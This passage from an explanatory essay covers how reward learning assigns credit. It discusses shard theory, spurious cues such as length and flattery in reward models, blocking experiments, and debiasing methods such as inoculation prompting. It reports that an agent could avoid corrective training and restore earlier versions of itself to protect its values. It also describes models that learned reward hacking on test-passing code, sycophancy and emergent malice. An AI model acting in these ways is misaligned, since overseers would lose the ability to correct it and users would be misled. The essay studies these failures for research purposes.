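Later in the story, the robot develops more advanced concepts that might replace "diamond". Turner argues that the diamond concept "gradient starves" them because it already leads to reward. This resembles blocking, but *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* does not mention blocking or a reward prediction error. The robot learns by policy gradient, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Suppose it either approaches or stays away, and its probability p of approaching is a logistic function of the summed weights. If only approaching earns the reward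 r, the expected change in each weight is

α r p (1 − p) xᵢ

The weight updates for all the features present share the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the weights add up to 0 and only 0.018 when they add up to 4, so a concept that arrives after the robot has learned to approach gains very little weight. This protection against miscrediting the concept would be weaker in a new and difficult maze, where the robot still often chooses wrongly.

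Other descriptions of shard theory imply less competition. One suggestion is that the brain strengthens whatever computations were running in the last 30 seconds but not just before that. Computations that ran by accident would fade because they would not reliably precede reward, but any that reliably preceded it could gain strength regardless of the others. That resembles the Hebbian rule, which shows no blocking, and would leave the agent with many proxies for reward. Shard theory therefore does not settle whether an early concept prevents a later one from gaining credit.

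Turner expects the diamond concept to gain the most because the robot's tasks vary while diamonds accompany every reward. A delta-rule calculation supports this. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with its own cue, and all cues have equal salience. Every correction to a task cue's weight also applies to the diamond cue's weight. If all weights start at zero, the diamond cue ends with a weight of 10/11 and each task cue with 1/11. But any other concept that accompanies every reward would share the diamond's advantage. With one such concept, it and the diamond would each end with 10/21.

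Reward itself is an obvious example of a cue that accompanies the intended one. One critic of shard theory argues that as training becomes more varied, fewer spurious features stay perfectly correlated with reward, so training increasingly favours agents that pursue reward directly. Turner had argued that a network would not know about reward early in training, when its main values form. He has since withdrawn that argument for language models, which learn about reward from text before reward training begins. He still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce a system that mainly seeks reward.

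Another objection is that the designers might sometimes reward the wrong object. A concept of what they will reward could then predict reward better than "diamond" and eventually replace it. Turner replied that he imagined between 50 and 1,000 trials, and that occasional mistakes would do little harm.

The number of trials matters a lot under the delta rule. Suppose half the objects are diamonds, and the designers fail to reward a diamond on 1 per cent of trials and wrongly reward another object on another 1 per cent. "Diamond" starts with a weight of 1, and a rival concept that predicts the rewards actually given, including the mistakes, starts with 0. At a learning rate of 0.2, "diamond" keeps a weight of about 0.90 after 50 trials but only 0.14 after 1,000. Turner's reply is stronger if the mistakes are random slips, since no concept could predict them.

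In Turner's story, the robot eventually learns how training changes it. It then avoids experiences that would make it care less about diamonds, and it may arrange to restore an earlier version of itself if its values begin to drift. An agent that had come to value shiny objects could likewise avoid the trials that would correct it. It would do so deliberately, unlike Denrell and March's learners, which miss corrective evidence by accident. The penalised trials therefore have to come early, before the robot knows enough about its training to behave well just to protect its values.

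## Spurious cues in trained reward models

Developers of language models train reward predictors, called reward models, to score answers. Researchers have found that length, formatting, jargon or agreement with the user can change an answer's score even when its content is no better. Their measurements show much more clearly which cues get credit than why those cues get it.

### Learning from comparisons

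A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the answer that a rater preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption about such choices, the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a linear scorer, let dᵢ be the value of cue i in the preferred answer minus its value in the rejected one. The preferred answer's margin is m = Σ wᵢdᵢ, and training changes each weight by

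α (1 − p) dᵢ, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The factor 1 − p is the shared error. It shrinks as the margin grows, so the model learns little from pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. A cue with the same value in both answers has a difference of zero, so its weight doesn't change. Two equally long answers therefore leave length's weight unchanged, and only a pair in which the shorter answer is preferred can lower it.

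### Four explanations for the same credit

Suppose a trained reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Raters may like long answers. If so, people comparing two answers that differ only in length should also choose the longer one. Or the network may measure correctness badly and use length to compensate, like the learner with the noisy checker. Length should then affect scores most on questions where the network can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

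Length and correctness may also be so closely correlated in the training pairs that few pairs separate them. If so, adding pairs with short, correct winners would shift credit from length to correctness. Finally, length may have gained credit early and blocked correctness from gaining it. In that case, training on the same pairs in a different order would have produced different weights. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same cue.

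### Do raters like the cue?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with human judgment. It tests five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to 100 queries to contain more of the cue, then rewrote the results without it, so that both versions were products of rewriting. Four reward models scored the two versions, and three people judged each pair.

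Averaged over the five cues, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs, but the rate varied widely between cues. The models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15 per cent. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the models' training data, when only one answer had this structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The simplest explanation for the models' preference for lists is that raters like them.

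In training comparisons where only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4 per cent of the time. But when the researchers varied only the jargon, the reward models and the people disagreed on more than half the pairs.

A reward model's choices would sometimes differ from the raters' even if it had learned their taste exactly. A cue that wins 54.4 per cent of the time has a weight of only 0.18 in the Bradley-Terry model. But if two answers differ only in jargon, any positive weight on jargon gives the version with it the higher score every time. If each person independently chose jargon with a probability of 54.4 per cent, a majority of three would choose it in about 57 per cent of pairs, and the model would disagree with them on the other 43 per cent. Similarly, a rate of 89.5 per cent for lists is not evidence of a large weight.

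Disagreement above 50 per cent is harder to explain this way. It suggests that people do not like jargon for its own sake and that jargon in the training data often accompanied something they did like. Disagreement was also above 50 per cent for vagueness. But with 100 pairs per cue, a rate slightly above half is weak evidence, and the four reward models are not four independent tests because they all learned from the same data collection.

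The people in the experiment were also not the annotators who had labelled the training data. They had to justify their choices in writing, which may have made them more critical of jargon. Rewriting also rarely changes just one cue. In a published example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended duration and a claim about stress hormones, so a reader could prefer it for its content.

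The reward models chose the flattering version, which agreed with the user, about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6 per cent of individual pairs. Matching averages are therefore not enough to show that the models judge each pair as people do. Two judges who each chose the flattering version at random half the time would disagree on 50 per cent.

Endorsing a user's false belief is a more serious form of agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of N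 answers, a larger N made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the raters. They prove that endorsing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the raters' log-odds of preferring the endorsing answer, averaged over pairs of one of each, are positive. Endorsing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. Suppose an endorsing answer has a 60 per cent chance of beating each of nine corrections, but only a 1 per cent chance of beating a tenth, especially good one. Endorsing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so corrections get the higher average reward.

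The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. These assumptions rule out a poorly represented quality, a shortage of informative pairs and blocking, so the proof is not evidence against any of them. The measurement is also inconclusive. All the answers that endorsed the user's belief were wrong, and a reward model that had not learned the fact might have given them high scores whatever the user believed. Scoring the same answers after a neutral question would show whether the high scores depended on the user's belief.

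Independent evidence suggests that raters contribute to the bias. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Developers could test this by having other people label the same answers.

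### Can the model judge what it is supposed to reward?

A reward model that cannot detect whether an answer is correct can score it on little except surface features such as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they produced a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a longer version of the correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. If length has no effect, a reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

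The oldest model did no better than chance with the short correct answers, but it chose the long ones at a high rate. This fits the second explanation, because the model credited length on a task where it could not measure correctness. The evidence would be stronger if the same model gave less credit to length on problems where it could measure correctness. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that it credited length everywhere.

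Several newer models favored short answers instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. If pairs with shorter winners are common enough, the preference rule can give length a negative weight. The reversal is good evidence that the direction of the length bias depends on the training data, but it does not show whether those data came from raters who liked brevity. Mistakes introduced by lengthening an answer could also have lowered the long answers' scores.

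The five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers began a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly. Raters may like confidence, or confident answers may have been right more often in the training data. The experiment had no human judgments of the same pairs, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

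*SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models perform close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style. A model could perform at chance because it cannot judge content, or because it judges content reasonably well but style pushes its scores about as strongly in the opposite direction.

How much a network relies on a cue depends on how easily it can use the cue as well as how well the cue predicts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied these two properties separately and found that image networks relied on easily available features more than their predictive value justified. Length is presumably easy for almost any language model to use, whereas checking a mathematical answer requires working through the problem. A reward model might therefore be able to represent correctness and still give length more credit than the data warrant. The experiments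 did not involve reward models, so this is only a plausible extension.

### How closely do the cues go together?

Length has been a known problem for several years. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy trains against a reward model. Across three datasets, they found that RLHF relied on making answers longer "to a surprising extent". That finding doesn't explain why length earned reward.

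Near-redundancy alone is probably not the explanation, at least in two widely used collections of human preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model following a preference for longer answers reproduces 57.1 per cent of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7 per cent in PRISM, so people often chose the shorter answer. In the earlier example of slow correction, by contrast, 99 per cent of the long answers were correct.

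Length could still correlate more strongly with quality than with the raters' choices, because raters make mistakes. If they choose the better answer 70 per cent of the time regardless of length, the longer answer is better in about 69 per cent of pairs. The shorter answer is still better in nearly a third of pairs. A reward model that measures quality well should learn from that many counterexamples, so it seems more likely that raters prefer longer answers or that the model measures quality poorly.

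Those two explanations are hard to separate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers with supporting evidence, which tend to be longer. It does not settle whether human preferences would otherwise be completely independent of length.

Test sets contain such cues too. *UNMASK* (2026) used no reward model in its search for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In Focus, one of the six subsets, length and formatting were the main features associated with the *rejected* answers. A reward model that penalised length could therefore score well there without judging the content. In another subset, none of 95 candidate features was significant, though the method may have missed some.

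The clearest case that does not depend on raters' tastes comes from Tien, He and colleagues' *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used a known reward function to label more than 52,000 pairs of simulated robot movements, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained a policy on that reward model. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

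| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon closer to the mouth almost always meant moving it further back. The reward model credited the backward movement, and the policy therefore carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Poor policy training was not the cause, because the learned reward scored these failures above the movements of the successful policy.

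This fits near-redundancy well but does not completely rule out poor representation. The inputs were enough to calculate the true reward, but the network had to compute an absolute distance, while the misleading signed distance was directly available. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities greatly improved the policy and slightly improved the reward model's accuracy, so the training data must have contained some evidence against those inputs. Tien and colleagues trained on all kinds of pairs together, so they could not detect an effect of training order.

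Real preference data can also contain cues that nobody would think to vary. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was used to train 20 of them and withheld from the other five. The answers in the PRISM dataset came from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of the reward models' performance was which language model had written an answer. When a usually preferred language model lost a comparison, reward models that had trained on that pair did moderately worse than usual at ranking the two answers, and those that had not trained on it did much worse.

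This pattern suggests that the reward models credited the style of the language models that people usually preferred, and then memorised some of the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues also report that reward models rely too much on length and compliance when they rank unseen pairs. But they estimated each cue's influence by regression, without varying the cues. A language model's identity may partly reflect real quality that their 84 annotated features missed, so crediting it may be sensible.

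### A test for blocking

None of these studies changed the order in which a reward model was trained on the cues, so none can show that an early cue blocked a later one. There is evidence that cues compete in networks of this general kind. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, a simple spurious cue competes with an "exclusive or" rule and eventually suppresses it. But both were in the data from the start, so the result is closer to overshadowing, or gradient starvation, than to blocking, which requires one cue to be trained first.

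Isolating blocking requires training a reward model in two phases. In the first, the two answers in each pair are equally correct and the longer one is preferred. In the second, the preferred answer is both correct and longer. A control model has the same second phase, but in its first phase the preferred answer is determined by an irrelevant cue, such as a greeting. In the second phase, the greeting is the same for both answers in a pair. Both models are then tested on pairs of equally long answers that differ only in correctness. If length has blocked correctness, the first model will score correct answers above incorrect ones by a smaller margin than the control does.

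The experimenter sets all the labels, so raters' tastes don't affect them. Both models start from the same network and train on identical second-phase pairs, so a difference between them can't be explained by the network's ability to represent correctness or by the redundancy of the cues. Training a third model on correctness alone would show whether the network can learn that cue at all.

The linear preference rule predicts the size of the effect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 pairs in the first phase, length has a weight of 4.57 when the second phase begins. Correctness then gains credit as follows.

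| Pairs in the second phase | Weight of correctness after length training | Weight of correctness in the control | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.45 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.64 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 3.80 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | 4.95 | 0.46 |

Under the delta rule, the blocking index did not depend on the number of compound trials. Here it falls slowly as training continues, because the error never reaches zero and correctness keeps gaining weight. But length gains exactly as much as correctness on every second-phase pair, so its weight stays 4.57 higher. Even after long training, a long wrong answer would outscore a short correct one by 4.57, whereas the two would tie in the control. The test should therefore include pairs in which the cues conflict, since an experimenter who saw only the falling index could conclude that blocking had mostly disappeared.

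Nobody appears to have published this test on a reward model. Qiao's experiment came closest. It included a control that also began with an irrelevant cue, but it measured blocking in a network's memory of a single input rather than in its permanent weights.

Experiments on other networks suggest that learning a feature first gives it an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than the linear calculation implies. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks on an easy feature and a hard one. Training on the hard feature first increased its share of the network's internal representation, but the easy feature still dominated. *Representation biases* (2025) likewise concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference in representation. Neither result measures credit, since a feature can take up little of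 a representation and still determine the output.

The timing of a cue's head start may matter too. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) briefly stopped one of a network's two pathways from learning. Doing this during the first 15 passes through the data changed which features each pathway learned, but doing it between passes 100 and 115 did not. The pathways also competed more strongly in deeper networks. The experiment involved competing pathways rather than competing cues, but if reward models behave similarly, a two-phase test that gives length its head start late in training could miss the effect.

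## Training methods that move credit to the intended cue

Developers who know which cue they intend to reward can add training data in which the cues do not always occur together, or they can account for the unwanted cue separately, so that the main predictor is less likely to learn it. These options are better than using an unexpectedly large reward or weight decay. A large reward can unblock a cue, and weight decay can even out a lopsided split of credit, but neither favours correctness over length.

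### Trials that separate the cues

The predictor trained only on long correct answers splits credit equally between correctness (C) and length (L). The table shows where its weights settle after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | C | L |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answers earn 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long correct answers earn 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Long wrong answers earn 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
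| Short correct answers earn 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long correct answers earn 1, long wrong answers earn 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long correct answers earn 1, short correct answers earn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long wrong answers earn 0, short correct answers earn 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on long correct answers always changes the weights of the length cue (L) and the correctness cue (C) equally, so doubling the reward for these answers only rescales the weights. Training on long wrong answers removes L's credit without giving it to C, which leaves the predictor scoring a long correct answer at 0.5. C gains the missing 0.5 only if training also includes long correct answers. Training on short correct answers raises C's weight to 1, so the predictor then scores a long correct answer at 1.5. When training on long correct answers resumes, L loses its credit through overexpectation.

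The last three mixtures give the same result here, but their results differ if the setting has its own weight. Suppose C, L and the setting each start with a third of the credit. Adding long wrong answers to the long correct ones still brings C to 1 and the other two to 0. Adding short correct answers instead brings L to 0 but leaves C and the setting at 0.5 each, because the two always occur together. Length then no longer affects the score, but being correct adds only half of what it should. Training on all three kinds of answer brings C to 1 and the other two to 0, whatever the starting weights.

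When a reward model learns from pairs, a pair of equally long answers can raise C but doesn't change L. A pair in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one raises C and lowers L by the same amount. If the label is a tie, the shared error is 0.5 − p instead of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. A tie between a long and a short answer that are equally correct changes only L, moving it towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 125 such ties would reduce L from 2 to 0.1.

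*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that uses both preferences and ties. A language model lists the qualities that ought to matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair, with the better version marked as the winner. These pairs are meant to raise the credit given to the intended cues.

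Crome creates ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the pair is labelled a tie, but any difference in length or style remains. Nobody has to list the spurious cues in advance, which is an advantage over methods that target only length. The ties also help when a rewrite changes more than it should. If a more accurate answer is also longer, training on the counterfactual pair gives some credit to length, and training on the same pair under an unrelated question takes that credit away.

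Before training, Crome discards the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly and with high confidence. These pairs would have changed the weights very little.

Crome improved average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by up to 5.4 per cent, though the introduction also gives 4.5 per cent. Accuracy rose by up to 13.2 per cent on safety questions and 7.2 per cent on reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of N answers and found consistent gains as N grew. This is a useful test because a larger N gives rare spurious cues more chances to affect which answer is picked.

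These figures measure accuracy, not how much credit each cue receives. A linear scorer that learns to ignore length for irrelevant answers must ignore it for all answers, but a network could learn to ignore length only when the answer is off-topic and still reward it otherwise. Training on ties between relevant, equally good answers would prevent this, and Srivastava and colleagues also describe neutral pairs of that kind. The method also depends on the language model to identify which features should matter. If that model treats jargon as expertise, the scorer will learn the same error from the counterfactual pairs.

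### Predicting from the unwanted cue first

The second approach leaves the data unchanged. A separate component first learns to predict reward from the unwanted cue alone, in this case length. The main predictor then learns whatever the component failed to predict. Finally, the developers discard the component, which is supposed to remove the influence of length on the predicted reward.

Around 2019, researchers in language understanding used this method by training a "bias-only" model on suspicious features, such as the number of words two sentences shared, and then training the main model to account for what the first model left unexplained. For reward models, the best-known descendant is ODIN, a 2024 method that Srivastava and colleagues list among earlier remedies. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and uses only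 the second to train the policy.

The method works well when raters actually like length and the cues vary independently. Suppose all four combinations of short or long and correct or wrong are equally common, and that being correct and being long each add 0.5 to the reward. If both parts also have a weight for the setting, the component learns a weight of 0.5 for length, and the main predictor then learns 0.5 for correctness and zero for length. More data from the same raters could not have achieved this, because they would have kept rewarding length.

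With a saturating loss, the component also makes the main predictor learn more from counterexamples. If the component adds 2 to the margin of whichever answer is longer, the main predictor starts with an error of 0.12 when the longer answer wins and 0.88 when the shorter one wins. Each counterexample therefore has about seven times the effect of an ordinary pair at first.

When length and correctness are correlated, though, the component takes too much credit. Suppose half of the long answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest are wrong and earn 0. Ordinary training would give C a weight of 1 and L a weight of 0. Because the component's only input is length, it predicts the average of 0.5. The main predictor then fits the remainders, 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, with weights of 1 for C and −0.5 for L. When the component is removed, the main predictor penalises length.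 ODIN has the same difficulty in principle. If correct answers are longer on average, an output based on these two cues can be uncorrelated with length only if it penalises length or ignores correctness.

The method fails completely on the original training set, where every answer is both correct and long. Length alone predicts the full reward, so the component's weight reaches 1, leaving nothing for the main predictor to learn, and both of its weights stay at 0. This repeats Kamin's blocking experiment, except that the developers have pretrained the cue they don't want, so correctness is blocked. Stopping the component's training early would not help. If it predicted 90 per cent of the reward, C and L would still split the remaining 10 per cent equally.

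### Inoculation prompting

A similar idea, called inoculation prompting, has worked surprisingly well on language models that learn from example answers, even when the wanted and unwanted traits always occur together. Two groups published it independently in October 2025. Developers include a request for the unwanted trait in the training prompt, then remove the request after training, hoping that the trait will disappear too. This method trains the policy rather than a reward predictor.

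In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompts mentioned capitals instead, the trained model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

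A length component would have failed on data like these, because the two traits always appeared together. A reward is a single number, so once length predicts it, no error is left to learn from. An answer, by contrast, has many properties, each with its own error. The Spanish prompt predicts the answer's language but not its capital letters, so the error for capitals remains and the model can learn from it. Inoculation therefore needs a prompt that predicts the unwanted property but not the wanted one.

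Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simple formula for this. For any trait,

change without the prompt = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already produces)

where k is the share of the learning that carries over once the prompt is gone. Suppose a model shows a trait at a level of 10 out of 100, the training data show it at 80, and k is 1. An irrelevant prompt would let the trait rise to 80. A prompt that already produces a level of 60 limits the rise to 30, and one that produces 80 prevents it. If the prompt produces 90, the trait falls to 0, below where it started.

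This has the same form as the delta rule. The prompt and the model's default behaviour act as two cues in a compound, the bracket is the shared error, and k is the default behaviour's share of the total salience. A prompt that fully produces the trait blocks further learning, and one that produces too much of it causes overexpectation. In a small test with several traits, Wichers and colleagues found values of k close to 1, and in one case the trait fell as the formula predicts. Tan and colleagues suggest that models learn only what is surprising, which is almost exactly Kamin's explanation of blocking in rats. Neither group draws the parallel with conditioning.

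In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, a task close to reward prediction because the output is a score. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relationship, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. With the best wording, telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts about food or shoe size did much worse. Ambiance could not completely block the other cues, because it narrowed the rating to 3 or 4 without determining which.

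The other experiments concerned unwanted behaviour. One model was trained on code that passed only the visible test. It later wrote correct code more often if its training prompts had asked for such cheating, and with two of the four prompts it did better than before training. Another model was trained on conversations in which the user's solution was always right. Training prompts that asserted the user was correct mostly reduced its later agreement with wrong solutions. Training prompts that asked it to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement, as expected if each property has its own prediction error.

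In four of the five cases tested, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the model trained on cheating code, which had no earlier training in following instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, so according to the formula they should have prevented nothing, but they worked. Perhaps the model learned during training to associate cheating with a prompt that described it, which left less for the default behaviour to gain. This would be overshadowing, with k well below 1.

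Prompts can also keep a model from learning wanted traits. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, a prompt for playfulness prevented it from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already accounted for both. This is a milder form of the failure seen with the length component. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection in two of the four settings, whereas blocking persisted in Kamin's rats after three times as many compound trials.

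### Traits that stay behind triggers

Tan and colleagues also applied the technique to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broader malice in three settings. The models still wrote insecure code, which the prompt did not target.

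But telling the inoculated models that they were evil brought the malicious behavior back, and telling them "You write secure code" did so to some degree. The delta rule suggests one reason. If the training prompt does not produce the whole trait at first, it gains some of the missing credit and becomes a stronger trigger. Later prompts that share words or meaning with it would then produce part of the trait, just as an animal responds to a tone similar to the one it was trained with.

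The same researchers ran an experiment that closely resembles a blocking design. They trained a model to answer in German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob", then trained it further on German answers only. After further training with a neutral prompt, the model answered in German even as Bob, but after further training with "You are Alice", it still answered in Spanish as Bob. The name Alice already predicted German, so the further training put little pressure on the model to change its behaviour under other prompts.

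Both versions had the same first stage and the same German answers, so the earlier association with Alice is the likely cause. When the researchers left out the first stage, the Alice prompt gave no protection. That comparison is weaker evidence on its own, because the model had never learned to answer in Spanish as Bob. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capitals, one name worked about as well as a direct instruction, and the other had a weaker effect. These results are the nearest thing to a demonstration of blocking in a language model's permanent weights, although they concern a policy and not a reward model.

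### Explaining away, derived and tested

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive inoculation prompting from the standard objective for training a policy, which rewards good answers but penalises departures from the starting model. Let A be the logarithm of how many times more likely the prompt makes an answer. Training with the prompt then leaves a remaining reward of

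remaining reward = observed reward − βA

where β is the strength of the penalty. (A term that is the same for every answer to a question makes no difference.) Suppose the training data make an answer 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model, so the observed reward is β log 20. If the prompt also makes the answer 20 times as likely, the remaining reward is zero. If it makes the answer only 5 times as likely, β log 4 remains to be learned.

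Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining away and present it as Bayesian inference, not conditioning. They show that several other methods do the same thing: pushing the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, filtering out examples that show the trait, or subtracting a score for it from the reward. They tested these methods with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of answers and treats the change in each answer's log-probability as its reward. This makes the connection with reward predictors closer than in the earlier experiments.

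A controlled test used training data in which 5 per cent of the examples had been rewritten to add one trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. Inoculation prompting and the other methods substantially reduced the trait. On a real preference dataset, however, attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, usually reduced emojis and tables as well. Inoculation prompting did not consistently help preserve refusals of harmful requests, and the researchers dropped it. Subtracting a score from the reward was the most reliable method there, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

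They attribute the difficulties mainly to the assumption that traits contribute to reward independently, which fails whenever the unwanted trait overlaps with something else, as playfulness did with empathy. They also targeted four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics, and found a statistically reliable reduction only in invented web links on sensitive topics. The controlled test shows that explaining away can work in a realistic training process, but the experimenters had chosen the trait in advance and inserted it themselves, so the problem was easier than the one developers usually face.

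A prompt can account only for behaviour it can produce. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first train on the unwanted trait alone. They freeze this adapter and attach it to the model, train a second adapter on the actual task, and then discard the first. This is the same method as the length component, applied to a policy.

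In one experiment, researchers trained a model on French answers encoded with a cipher, aiming to teach it French but not the cipher. The model could not produce the cipher on request before training. With an inoculation adapter, it learned some French, despite never seeing an unencoded French word in training, and did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompts did not prevent it from learning the cipher. The adapters also worked well at preventing models from learning hate speech, which safety-trained models refuse to write even when a training prompt asks for it.

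Adapters left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than prompts. With prompts, the unwanted trait could return in response to a later prompt that shared keywords with the original or even negated it. A frozen adapter cannot gain credit during task training, and no wording in a later prompt resembles it, which may be why the simplest version did best on triggers. That version also suppressed the unwanted traits most strongly, but it retained less of the wanted ones. Two variants that learned when to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less and left more triggers.

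Averaged over nine experiments with five families of models, the adapters offered better compromises than the alternatives, but the confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Riché and colleagues also cite a 2025 report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, which the two original papers had not tested. In this setting, a prompt that requests bad behaviour can also produce more of it, because the model generates its own training answers.

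### Checking where the credit went

The simplest way to check whether any of these methods worked is to vary one cue at a time. High accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough to confirm it. A repaired reward model should give two equally correct answers the same score whatever their length, and if only one of two equally long answers is correct, it should score that one higher. The check should look for a bias against long answers as well as a bias towards them, because a predictor trained on what another component leaves unexplained can end up penalising length.

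Tan and colleagues used single-cue probes to track learning during training. They asked ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H₂O, and measured the probabilities of answers that showed only one of the two traits, such as "WATER" (capitalised English) and "Agua" (uncapitalised Spanish). When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the capitalised English answers soon became highly probable, while the probability of the uncapitalised Spanish answers levelled off early.

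Testing cues one at a time can miss errors that appear only in combinations. For example, the predictor scored each of the ten features correctly alone but scored them far too high together. Developers should therefore also test combinations that never occurred in training, especially those a policy could easily produce. They could start by comparing short correct answers with very long wrong ones. The restaurant reviews with the reversed relationship are another example. After inoculation, the new combinations should include ordinary questions paired with prompts that resemble the training prompt.

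A third check is to train the predictor again with the phases in the opposite order. If eight trials with length alone come before the compound trials, C settles at 0.03, as in the blocking example. If eight trials with correctness alone come first, C settles at 0.97. The compound trials are the same in both cases, so such a large difference means they did not determine how credit was split, and the developers need trials that separate the cues. With a saturating loss, some of the difference could also come from an initial advantage that further training has not yet removed.

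Agreement between the two orders is less informative, because the predictor that gave polish twice as much credit as a checker's noisy estimate would end up doing so whichever cue it met first. The only way to reveal the problem is to add polish to an answer without improving it, then compare the change in score with the judgment of people who can tell that the answer is no better.
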